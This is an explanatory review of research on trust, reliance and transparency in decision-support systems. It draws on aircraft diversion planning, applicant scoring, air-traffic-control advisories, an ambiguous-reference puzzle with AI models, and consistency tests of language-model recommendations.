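# Trust and transparency in decision-support systems under ambiguity and unexpected behaviour

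## Trust, reliance and transparency in decision support

A decision-support system is a computer system that recommends an action or a judgement and leaves the final decision to a person. Such systems help clinicians choose treatments, recruiters sort applicants, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Many are quite simple. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, cites a list that includes automatic reminders and standard sets of orders for a given condition, as well as help with diagnosis.

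US law exempts certain clinical software from regulation as a medical device, partly according to whether the software supports a decision or makes it. The guidance sets out four conditions for the exemption. One is that the maker intends health professionals to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about an individual patient. This condition concerns the maker's intent, and only studies of users can show whether busy doctors actually review the basis and whether doing so improves their decisions.

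Some decision-support systems are autonomous in the sense that they gather information and form a recommendation without a person directing each step, though a person still decides what to do with the result. One example is NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, describes it as a tool that helps a dispatcher on the ground find another place for an aircraft to land when its destination is unavailable. The planner collects weather reports and forecasts, the aircraft's position and equipment status, and data on terrain and runways. From these it estimates the risk of flying to each runway within 200 nautical miles, and it recommends the one with the lowest risk. A dispatcher could do the same work by hand, but it would be slow, and an emergency leaves little time. The dispatcher can still look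 up the weather and charts behind the recommendation, ask the planner to assess another airport, or send the aircraft somewhere else.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers distinguish trusting a system from using it, and many start from a definition of trust that comes from the study of people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness must come from an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, and it must hold whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party.

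On this definition, trust arises only where there is something to lose, and it is a willingness to take a risk rather than the act of taking one. Mayer and colleagues used that difference to distinguish trust from behaviour that merely resembles it. An employee may cooperate with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm done. People also cooperate when they have no alternative. A dispatcher with several aircraft to land and no time to check anything may follow the planner's recommendation for that reason, and an observer who saw only the decision would mistake it for trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either, since employees hide bad news from a boss who predictably punishes whoever delivers it.

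The 1995 definition was written for relations between people, and it assumes that the trusted party seems to act with a will of its own. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, adapted the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile this attitude with the willingness described in the 1995 definition, using the example of a car's navigation system. The driver's attitude is that the system will probably get them there on time, and this makes them willing to follow the suggested route. For most purposes, trust can mean a user's willingness to depend on the system when something is at stake. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, for instance by asking users how far they agree that they would feel comfortable relying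 on the system in future.

Reliance is how the user acts on the advice, whether by accepting, adjusting or rejecting it. A dispatcher who takes the recommended airport but picks a different runway has adjusted the advice. Researchers measure reliance by recording users' decisions.

Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. According to Lee and See, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour only as far as circumstances permit. An operator may trust an automated aid and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may also have little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026),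 in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and concluded that a drop in reported trust does not consistently bring a matching drop in reliance. The evidence is thin, since only one of the six studies deliberately exposed users to the system's errors, but it is reason enough not to treat a questionnaire score as a record of what people did.

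Trustworthiness, a property of the system rather than the user, is how far the system deserves trust. It depends mainly on how often the system is right and in which cases. Mayer and colleagues named ability, benevolence and integrity as the main components of trustworthiness in people. They stressed that ability is specific to a domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer. Benevolence is awkward to look for in software. Lee and See refer instead to performance, process and purpose, meaning what the automation achieves, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. All three could matter to a dispatcher. For example, an automated planner might have an excellent record in ordinary diversions but use a method that copes badly with a damaged aircraft.

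### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See plot the user's trust against the system's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust lies below it, where trust falls short.

A user's trust can match a system's capability on average and still be wrong in nearly every case. Suppose a planner finds the best runway 19 times out of 20 in calm weather and 12 times out of 20 in thunderstorms, and that half of all diversions happen in each. Overall, it is right about 78% of the time. A dispatcher who expects that accuracy in all weather trusts the planner too little in calm weather and too much in storms. Lee and See use two further terms to describe such problems. Resolution is how finely a user's trust reflects differences in capability.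 This dispatcher's resolution is poor because their trust stays the same across a wide range of capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part or function of the system rather than the whole.

In a 1997 review of how people use automation, published before this graph, Parasuraman and Riley named two consequences of poor calibration. They called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Misuse leads people to stop monitoring properly. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned while the crew let the ship drift off course for at least a day, until it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they describe paper mills that lost much of the benefit of automated controllers because operators rejected them.

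False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley. This is partly because even an alarm that is quite accurate by most standards will be wrong most of the times it sounds if the fault it detects is rare enough. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and an alarm catches every such fault but also sounds on one healthy flight in a hundred. Over a thousand flights, crews will hear about eleven alarms, and ten of them will be false. Crews will learn to ignore the alarm because its designer set the sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

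Misuse originally meant leaving automation running when a person should have stepped in, and disuse meant refusing to use it at all. Researchers can define these errors more exactly when a system gives advice case by case. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. These are misuse and disuse, respectively, at the level of a single decision.

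| | The user accepts the advice | The user rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance (disuse) |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance (misuse) | Appropriate rejection |

The same person can make both errors in one afternoon. A high acceptance rate is therefore also weak evidence of appropriate reliance. A user who accepts all the advice of a system that is right nine times in ten will do well most of the time, but as Raees and Papangelis observe, that user is only complying. In their view, appropriate reliance requires being able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

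Raising trust and calibrating it are different goals, and they can conflict. If users already trust a system too much, a display that increases their trust will do harm, however much they like the display. Fike and colleagues therefore argue that designers of high-stakes systems should aim to calibrate trust rather than maximize it.

### Transparency and explanation

Transparency is the information a system gives about its aims, reasoning, confidence and limits. It is the usual proposal for calibrating trust, since people plausibly judge a system better when they know something about how it works.

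Sadler and colleagues summarise two of the ways researchers divide up this information. Joseph Lyons, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, separates what a system conveys about itself and its task from what it conveys about its picture of the user, such as the user's state and preferences. Jessie Chen and colleagues, at the Army Research Laboratory, concentrate on information about the system and organise it around three things a user might want to know: what the system is doing or trying to do, why, and what will happen next. They do not require all three every time. In an emergency, the proposed action and its likely result may be enough, and reading the reasons could even do harm by delaying the decision.

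An explanation is a statement or display of why the system gave a particular output, and it is one of several forms of transparency. For example, a message that an aircraft has a 55% chance of completing its approach and landing is transparent about the planner's estimate, but it gives no reason for the figure or for choosing this airport over another. Adding that there is a strong crosswind on the runway would begin to explain the figure. A notice that the planner has no data on which airports have staff from the dispatcher's airline is another form of transparency, because it states a limit of the planner without explaining any particular output.

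Experiments on "transparency" can test different things. Some add a probability to a display and others add reasons, and conflating the two makes the evidence harder to interpret.

### A diversion with a 55% chance

In a case adapted from an experiment by Sadler and colleagues, in which airline pilots acted as dispatchers, an airliner cannot land at its destination. The planner recommends diverting it to a particular airport and displays a 55% chance that the landing will succeed at the first attempt. This is the best option available, but the dispatcher has not seen the alternatives. With passengers on board, a 55% chance looks reckless, and long experience suggests that there must be a better airport nearby.

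The dispatcher might be facing any of four things:

- An error. The planner may have used an out-of-date wind report, or its method may handle this type of aircraft badly.
- Information the dispatcher lacks. Another crew may just have reported severe turbulence on the way to the airport the dispatcher would have picked. The planner's calculation includes that report, and the dispatcher has not read it.
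- A different aim or method. The planner's risk estimate takes in the number of people living under the approach path, in case of a crash. The pilots in the experiment, asked what mattered most to them in an emergency, tended to mention the distance to the airport and whether it had services for their airline. Two competent judges with the same facts could rank the airports differently on those grounds.
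- An output that is unclear. A reader could easily take "55%" to mean a 45% chance of crashing. In fact the remaining 45% is the chance of a go-around, in which the pilot breaks off the approach and climbs away, usually to try again. That is unwelcome, particularly when fuel is short, but it is a routine manoeuvre.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and they call for different responses. Rejecting the advice is sensible if the planner has made an error, but a serious mistake if it has used a turbulence report that the dispatcher never saw. If the aims differ, someone has to decide whose priorities should govern the choice. If the dispatcher has misread the number, correcting the misreading may end the disagreement.

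A general disposition to trust or distrust the planner is of little use to the dispatcher, because it pushes them the same way in all four cases. The cases can also look identical on the screen, with each showing an airport, a runway and a percentage. What would help the dispatcher tell them apart?

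## Why a recommendation that looks wrong creates conflict

The dispatcher who doubts the 55% airport is comparing it with an idea of a good answer that they formed over years of work. When an output differs from what the user expected, researchers call the mismatch an expectation violation. It is often the only warning a user gets that a system has made an error, but it also occurs when the system is right and the user is wrong.

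### How a mismatch leads to a revision

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, describe how a recruiter judges job applicants with the help of a computer's scores. The recruiter reads a CV, forms a judgement, perhaps a rough one, and compares it with the score. If the two are close, the recruiter assumes the system has assessed the applicant correctly and moves on. If they are far apart, the recruiter goes back to the CV to find out why. The recruiter may notice an overlooked gap in the applicant's training and change their judgement. If nothing in the CV supports the score, the recruiter will not follow it and will probably think less of the system.

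Some users look at the system's output first and check it afterwards. The order can affect whether they doubt their own judgement or the system's. In one experiment in *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis on air traffic control, Westin (2017) timed the advice to appear before controllers had settled on a solution. Westin reasoned that later advice would force them to question their own decision, whereas the experiment was meant to test whether they would question the advice.

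The process can fail at any step. A user who has no evidence apart from the output has nothing to compare it with, and a novice's judgement may be too poor to expose an error. Finding a reason is especially difficult because users usually cannot see the system's reasoning. A dispatcher can ask a colleague why they suggested an odd airport. With software, Westin points out, people infer the method from the results, so if the answer matches their own, they tend to assume that the reasoning did too. When an automated aid makes a mistake, they are more inclined to blame a permanent hidden flaw than the circumstances, because they cannot see how the mistake happened.

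Before Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, there was little evidence that violated expectations reduce trust. They cite Kizilcec's study of grading, in which students trusted the grading system less when they received a lower grade than they expected, and a study of refused credit. A robot's unexpected action could reduce trust in the same way. A surprise can also be pleasant, as when a system picks out a good applicant whom the recruiter would have passed over, but Hunsicker and colleagues did not study that case, because the surprising scores in their experiment were wrong by design.

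### Six applicants, three of them scored too low

Hunsicker and colleagues recruited 218 German speakers online in 2022 and asked them to assess six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, participants saw a CV and an algorithm's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how well the person suited the job, then gave their own rating on the same scale. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate and three were 40 points too low, so an applicant who merited 60% appeared as a 20% match. The accurate scores came in one block and the wrong ones in another, in random order.

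"Accurate" here means close to the average judgement of six graduate students in industrial and organisational psychology, who had rated the applications beforehand. The researchers chose applicants on whom these students largely agreed, all of them rated between 50% and 70%. They settled on an error of 40 points after a pilot study of how large an error people would notice.

Half the participants also received an explanation with each score, in the form of a bar chart showing how much each of five features had counted for or against the applicant: work experience, type of education, final grade, English and Microsoft Office skills. The researchers hoped that the charts would expose the wrong scores. For instance, one applicant had an above-average final grade and fluent English, yet the chart showed both counting against the applicant, the grade strongly. Anyone who compared the chart with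 the CV could see that something was wrong.

After each applicant, participants reported on five-point scales how far they agreed that "The algorithm returned a value that I expected" and how much they trusted the algorithm. The researchers measured reliance as the distance between the participant's rating and the algorithm's score, so a smaller distance meant greater reliance.

When the algorithm scored three applicants in a row 40 points too low, participants noticed the errors, up to a point. Their average expectation violation was 3.36 for the wrong scores and 2.74 for accurate ones, and their trust fell from 2.97 to 2.53. They moved about 27 points away from the wrong scores, compared with 15 points from the accurate ones. But when they rated the algorithm's accuracy over each block as a whole, their ratings were only slightly lower for the block with wrong scores (2.51) than for the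 accurate block (2.72).

Hunsicker and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Accurate scores lowered expectation violation by 0.62 points compared with wrong ones, and each additional point of expectation violation went with 0.72 points less trust. Multiplying the two gives an effect through expectation violation of 0.45 points, about the same as the total 0.44-point difference in trust between accurate and wrong scores. With expectation violation in the model, accuracy had no remaining effect on trust. The same was true of how competent participants thought the system was.

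Reliance followed a different pattern. Of the 12.3-point difference in how far participants moved from the scores, 5.3 points went through expectation violation and 7.0 did not. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that anchoring partly explains this, meaning that a number pulls people's estimates towards it whether or not they believe it. The size of the adjustment fits this explanation, because participants saw that the scores were too low but corrected them by too little. If the wrong scores averaged about 20%, a 27-point adjustment took participants to 47% at most, well below the 60% that such applicants deserved.

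The mediation result is weaker evidence about causes than the coefficients suggest. In the plan the researchers registered before collecting data, perceived competence was the intermediate variable, and expectation violation was one of the things accuracy would affect. They made expectation violation central to the model while writing the paper, and they disclose the change. Participants also answered the questions about expectation and trust together, straight after each rating, so the results could mean that surprise lowers trust or that people who distrust an algorithm are readier to call its output unexpected. The experiment randomised the order of the blocks and whether participants saw explanations, but it did not vary what they expected. A better test would vary expectations directly, for example by telling some participants beforehand that the algorithm marks harshly.

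Only about 40% of the participants had experience selecting applicants, but accounting for this did not change the main results. The errors were also unusually easy to notice because they were large, all in the same direction and grouped together. Real errors are often smaller and more scattered, so users may well miss more of them.

The researchers had predicted that the explanatory charts would make wrong scores more surprising, but they found no sign of this. In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw the charts deviated less from wrong scores than those who did not, which was a small effect but in the harmful direction. The charts made no detectable difference when the scores were accurate. Participants with charts also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 against 2.58 for those without.

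The charts for the wrong scores had the same downward bias as the scores, with each bar one or two points too low on a scale from -2 to +2. A score of 20% above a row of negative bars looks coherent, and only a comparison with the CV would reveal the error. A chart that correctly showed a good grade and fluent English would have visibly contradicted the score. The experiment did not test how users would respond to such a chart, so it does not show that explanations in general hide errors.

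### Conflict over method

A recommendation can also look wrong when nobody has made an error. Suppose two aircraft at the same height and speed are approaching the same point at right angles. Under international rules, the aircraft with the other on its right should give way. Controllers often ignore this rule and turn whichever aircraft they prefer behind the other, since one instruction resolves the conflict and little monitoring is needed. Some turn both aircraft slightly, which shares out the delay. An algorithm that minimises extra distance or fuel may recommend another solution. All of these solutions keep the aircraft apart, and Westin notes that air traffic control has no agreed standard for which one is correct.

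Strategic conformance is how closely the system's way of solving a problem matches the user's own. Westin proposes that users have to work out what an unfamiliar method is doing before they can judge it, and that they may reject a good solution because of this effort. The work was motivated by the worry that controllers would refuse the more capable tools then in development. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, cite studies from several fields in which users accepted automation less readily as it gained authority over decisions.

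Earlier projects had tried to build software that solved conflicts as a controller would, but none could guarantee that its solutions would match the controller's. MUFASA, a project within the European air traffic management modernisation programme SESAR, avoided this problem by not using an algorithm. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in a simulator. Each two-minute scenario contained one pair of aircraft heading for a conflict among other traffic. The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recordings into advisories.

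When the controllers returned, they were given the same scenarios with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed. This time an "automation advisory" recommended a new heading, a new speed or both. Half the advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's, which was different but also safe. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, and if they rejected it they could solve the conflict themselves. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised their own solutions.

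Controllers accepted 75.0% of the replays of their own solutions and 56.6% of the replays of their colleagues' solutions. They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds rather than 5.9. This is good evidence that matching a controller's own method increases acceptance, at least among these sixteen people.

Traffic made about as much difference. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suspects that they did not evaluate the advice fully under pressure. Acceptance can evidently rise by about 18 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. The system's level of authority had no detectable effect. Some advisories lapsed after 15 seconds unless the controller approved them, and others took effect unless the controller vetoed them, but controllers seldom let the time run out, so the two arrangements differed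 little in practice.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The researchers were most intrigued by how often controllers rejected replays of their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, the web page of the follow-up project, puts the number at 61 of 256 replays, or 23.8%. Westin's thesis, a fuller account, gives 64, or 25%. The difference is too small to change the question of why they did so. Controllers might have been inconsistent, no longer liking a solution they had chosen a few weeks earlier. They might have been biased against automation, or against advice from any source. Or the display might not have made the purpose of the advisory clear.

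Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined all three possibilities in a small 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They tested 14 Swedish controllers, five of them experienced and nine trainees about to begin on-the-job training.

To measure consistency, the researchers had all 14 controllers solve the same right-angle conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. How consistent the controllers were depended on how the researchers described a solution. Eleven controllers were consistent in where they sent the aircraft they instructed first, with seven regularly sending it behind the other aircraft and four in front. But only three regularly gave the same instruction to the same aircraft, in each case a turn to the right.

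Westin's thesis extends this analysis to 30 controllers, including the original sixteen from Ireland, with similar results. Controllers were fairly consistent in broad choices but inconsistent in details such as the direction and size of a turn. Under a classification that begins with whether the controller instructed one aircraft or both, only two of the sixteen Irish controllers were consistent in all four of their conflicts. Controllers counted as consistent if they solved a conflict the same way in at least three of four attempts, so even a consistent controller's replayed solution will sometimes differ from their usual one. Westin adds that controllers may have learned from the first round that a particular solution was poor, in which case they had good reason to reject it later.

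To test for bias, the five experienced controllers were given advisories labelled as coming from either automation or another controller. They accepted 19 of the 20 across both labels, and a single rejection could hardly reveal a bias. Two of the five admitted accepting advisories they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, the group on average rated the supposedly human solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. Some preference for human advice may therefore exist without showing up in decisions, but five people are too few to tell.

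Nine trainees tested two versions of a display that showed which headings would bring an aircraft into conflict with others. The simpler version showed this only for the aircraft's current speed, while the richer one covered every speed the aircraft could fly. Trainees said the richer display made the reasons for a solution easier to understand but was more cluttered. They accepted advisories equally often with both. Across the two displays, they accepted 77.8% of advisories that matched their own style and 66.7% of those that did not, a difference of two advisories out of 18 that was not statistically significant.

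Another weakness of the display test is that the richer version showed more about the surrounding traffic but not why the system had chosen one solution over another. It also seems to have encouraged a few trainees to solve conflicts by changing speed, which they had seldom done with the simpler display. If a user's preferences depend partly on the display, advice that matches their style on one display may not match it on another.

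Inconsistency is the best supported of the three explanations, because the researchers observed enough variation to account for the rejections. This is still an inference, and Westin and colleagues conclude only that variation within individuals could have caused the rejections. The tests of the other two explanations, bias and display, were too small to rule either out.

### Personal advice against optimised advice

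A later SESAR project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with machine learning and tested more people. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and they analysed data from 32 of them. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they supervised a system that handled routine traffic and recommended heading changes when two aircraft came into conflict.

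There were three types of advice. Personal advisories followed the individual controller's habits, and group advisories followed those of the controllers as a whole. Optimised advisories were designed to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible, regardless of what controllers preferred. Each type was shown at three levels of detail: a line showing the new heading, the line with a diagram of the conflicting traffic, or the line and diagram with text stating the system's target separation.

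Controllers' agreement ratings were not always highest for personal advice, although they should have been if a match with the user's own method were what counted.

| | Aircraft converging at 68° | Aircraft converging at 134° |
|---|---|---|
| Italy (18 controllers) | Optimised advice rated above personal and group advice | No overall difference between the three types |
| Sweden (14 controllers) | Personal and optimised advice rated above group advice | Personal and group advice rated above optimised advice |

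In the Italian 68° scenario, controllers even rated the optimised advice as closer to their own way of working than the advice built to imitate them. The researchers attributed this partly to weaknesses in the imitation. Six solutions per conflict were too few to train a reliable model of one person, so they based the personal advisories on the regularities they could find. Most controllers also varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how far apart they kept the two aircraft.

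The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it came early, recommended small turns and aimed for a separation of roughly seven nautical miles. In Sweden it came late and aimed for more than ten, which may be why it was unpopular in the 134° scenario. The experiment cannot distinguish the effects of these features from the effect of matching advice to the user.

Greater transparency had no significant overall effect on how favourably controllers responded to the advice, and the trends were towards less favourable responses. This is probably because the added information made disagreements easier to see. A controller who sees only a line on the screen may accept a turn without noticing that it leaves ten miles between the aircraft, while one who reads the distance can compare it with the separation they would normally choose.

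The researchers divided controllers by how close their usual separation was to the one the optimised advice aimed for. The results mostly fitted the expected pattern. In the Italian 134° scenario, with the fullest information, the half whose habits were closer to the advice typically left their separation unchanged, while the other half changed it by 2.57 miles. These comparisons need caution because the groups had only seven or nine members and the researchers looked at seven measures under many conditions. If they tested every combination, they made 84 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about four significant results. They found eleven, one of which went against the pattern.

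Even if the result holds up, it would not count against transparency. Westin and colleagues argue that information about a system should help users decide whether its advice suits the situation, and that better understanding need not lead to more agreement. For controllers who disliked the separation, lower acceptance may have been a better informed choice.

### Making the system match the user

If mismatches cause rejection, an obvious and defensible remedy is to build systems that do what their users would have done. A tool that controllers refuse to use brings no benefit, however good its solutions. Controllers may need experience of a tool before they trust it, but may not use it for long enough unless they already trust it. Familiar advice could solve this problem. Where several solutions are equally safe, rejecting the unfamiliar one gains nothing and takes time that a busy controller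 may not have.

A system that always agrees with its user cannot correct the user's mistakes. Suppose a recruiter misjudges one applicant in five. A system that has learned to score exactly as the recruiter does will misjudge the same applicants. Its recommendations will never surprise the recruiter, who will accept them all and make no better decisions than without it. The constant agreement might even make the recruiter more confident in the errors.

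The MUFASA acceptance rates cannot measure this loss. The colleagues' solutions in that experiment were all workable, so a controller who rejected one was usually acting on preference, not turning down a needed correction. In hiring or medicine, the rejected advice may be correct.

Westin and colleagues concede in the 2015 paper that a conforming system will sometimes reproduce human errors. Westin's thesis warns that conformance can increase trust regardless of how well the system performs, so users' trust could be poorly calibrated. Westin also mentions the objection that a tool reinforcing each controller's habits would make their ways of working less alike, which would make it harder for them to hand traffic over to one another.

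Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, drew up design guidelines from the MAHALO results. The guidelines show how easily agreement with the user can be mistaken for correctness. They classify systems by conformance and transparency. A system high in both is "Perfect AI", which is "doing the right thing" for reasons the user understands. One that departs from the user's preferences is doing "a strange thing", whether or not the user understands it. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues conclude that the greatest benefits came from high conformance with low transparency, and that a system doing the right thing need not be transparent. But "right" here means only what the user would have done. Users have little need for an explanation of advice they already agree with, but they do need one if both they and the system are mistaken.

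However, the same guidelines also say that imitating controllers could make air traffic control less efficient and should not be the main objective. They say a system should seek better solutions while taking individual preferences into account where it can.

One hypothetical scheme in the 2015 paper would phase conformance out. The system would start with familiar advice and gradually move towards better solutions as the controller's trust grew, until it served as a kind of trainer. The weakness of this scheme is that a controller who had only seen advice that matched their own choices would not have learned how often the system is right when its advice differs. They might then follow its new advice uncritically, or take the first unfamiliar suggestion as a malfunction.

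A more promising compromise is to let users set some preferences and have the system optimise the rest. Westin and colleagues suggest doing this with separation distance. A controller who likes to keep aircraft eight miles apart could say so, and the system would look for the best solution within that limit. This would remove disagreements over aims and habits. It would not help the dispatcher whose preferred airport lies beyond turbulence that another crew has just reported, because the dispatcher needs to be told that their choice is worse and why. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend such explanations whenever a system goes against the user's preference. The MAHALO simulations did not test them, because the text on the controllers' screens stated the system's target separation but did not compare its solution with what the controller would have done.

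## When the request, the answer or the standard is ambiguous

A mismatch between a system's advice and the user's own judgement points to an error only if both answered the same question, from the same facts and by the same standard. Often they did not, because one of these was ambiguous:

- The wording. A request or an output may refer to more than one thing. A doctor asks for a summary of "the last scan" when the patient had two that day, or a dispatcher mistakes the planner's 55% for the odds of survival.
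- The evidence. The known facts may support more than one action. A patient's symptoms fit two illnesses that need different drugs, and the test that would separate them has not come back.
- The standard. People may disagree about what makes an answer good even when they have all the facts. No reference book settles whether a parent should take a promotion that means less time with the children.

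In each case the user may be unable to tell an error from a misunderstanding. If the summary mentions a finding the doctor does not recognise, the system may have misread the right scan or correctly read the other one. If the system recommends the drug the doctor would not have chosen, it may have overlooked a symptom or only given it less weight. The outcome may not show whether the system made an error, since a reasonable choice can turn out badly. Advice to take the promotion could rest on a mistake about the family's finances or on a view of money that the parent does not share, and the latter is not obviously an error.

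### Ambiguous wording: a puzzle with look-alike pieces

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied ambiguous wording with a puzzle. A person, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces. An AI model, the Worker, sees 24 pieces, many of them alike, and places whichever piece the Helper describes. "The pink spiral piece" sounds clear to a Helper who does not know that the Worker has two. Unlike a decision-support system, the Worker acts before anyone approves, but the Helper still has to decide whether to accept the result.

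In recordings of earlier games, the Worker often described its chosen piece vaguely, and sometimes it repeated the Helper's own ambiguous description. Such messages gave the Helper little evidence that the Worker had picked the right piece. The researchers showed such recordings to 210 people in the UK. Participants took the Helper's point of view and read the conversation up to one of the Worker's messages. They estimated the probability that the Worker had the right piece, then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or check, or give a more specific instruction. The Worker had picked the right piece in only about 36% of these moves.

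Each participant saw one of five versions of the messages.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description, plus doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, plus doubt expressed when the model's own estimates were uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
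| The original message and a view of the Worker's board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original message, participants accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. Adding about five words of description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones, without making the Worker sound less confident. The description helped because participants could compare it with the piece the Helper had asked for.

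Expressions of doubt helped further when they appeared only on wrong moves, but the researchers used the answer key to place them, and no working system has one. In a more realistic version, they asked the model separately for the probability of each available piece and added doubt when those probabilities were spread widely enough across the pieces. This version did no better than the description alone. It added doubt to 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, and acceptance of those right moves fell from 87% to 49%.

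This poor result reflects the quality of the signal more than the idea of signalling doubt. About 64% of the moves were wrong, so flagging moves at random would have picked out a wrong one about 64% of the time, and the model did so 69% of the time. A system that was better at detecting its own errors might come much closer to the version that used the answer key.

Other tests in the study suggest why the signal was weak. The model's uncertainty rose when the researchers made instructions vaguer, but hardly changed when they added look-alike pieces to the board, although errors rose from 19% to 50%. The model tended to switch to one of the look-alikes and favour it almost as strongly as it had favoured the right piece. This case is worrying for users because their request also seems clear to them.

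The models rarely asked what the Helper meant. When the researchers replayed individual moves with the board shown as an image, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. GPT-5 did ask more often where the original Worker had been wrong (22.3%) than where it had been right (11.1%). All three are OpenAI models, and the newest asked less often than its predecessor, so newer releases do not always do better on this.

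Participants only judged recordings, and the Worker never replied to them. The study therefore measured whether people notice a possible misunderstanding, but not whether they then clear it up.

### Judging a recommendation when there is no answer key

Every move in the puzzle was either right or wrong, but many recommendations can't be checked that way. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a way to examine recommendations from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, when nobody can look up the right answer. It uses "epistemic warrant" to mean the range of circumstances over which a recommendation has support. The paper adapts the term from philosophy, where warrant is what a true belief needs to count as knowledge.

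Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it by asking the model variations of a question and recording whether its preference reverses. They call the result a "reliance certificate". One of their example questions is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students.

| Variation | Example | Category if the preference reverses | What the user should settle |
|---|---|---|---|
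| Repeat the question | Ask it ten more times | No warrant | Whether the recommendation has any basis |
| Reword it | Swap the order of the options, or ask which is worse | No warrant | Whether the recommendation has any basis |
| Narrow it | Ask about engineering students | Conditional warrant | Which narrower case applies |
| Widen or shift it | Ask about high-school students | Basic warrant | Whether the decision reaches beyond the original question |

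The earliest failure in the table determines the category, and a recommendation that never reverses has strong warrant. A reversal does not always mean the model is at fault. If the model recommends a tablet for students in general and a laptop for engineers, the certificate has revealed a fact that the user needs to supply. If the recommendation changes when the same question is repeated, the options may be nearly equal. The proposal therefore suits ambiguous evidence, since it can direct the user to the missing fact as well as warn them to be careful.

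Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on seven models with 100 either-or questions. The same question could receive very different certificates from different models: GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had no warrant on 25 questions, and those of the small Llama 3.1 8B had none on 81. There were no right answers to compare with, so the researchers looked for indirect signs that the certificate measured what they intended. They tested six models on 40 further questions whose categories they had fixed in advance with experts' help. The average certificate followed the expected order, clearly for five of the six models, but it matched the exact category only 30% to 60% of the time.

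They also had 63 people answer the original 100 questions, with about 21 people answering each one. People tended to agree more on questions where a model's certificate was stronger. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six models and weak for the seventh.

The certificate detects inconsistency that a model's stated confidence can miss. Two models reported 100% confidence in their answers when asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one. Both reversed their answers when the researchers repeated and reworded the question.

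The certificate cannot show that a recommendation is correct. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything. A model that always favours graduates of famous universities, however the question is worded, would easily pass. Human agreement is not much protection against this, because language models learn from human writing and may share people's prejudices. People can also disagree about matters of fact. They split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, a question whose answer depends on how full each one is.

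The result also depends on the number of variations. A model passes if its preference stayed the same across roughly thirty questions, but one more question might have reversed it. The test can also be too harsh, because a single reversal means failure. A model that favours an option 95% of the time will reverse at least once in ten repetitions about 40% of the time, and the test will then put it in the same category as a model that is guessing.

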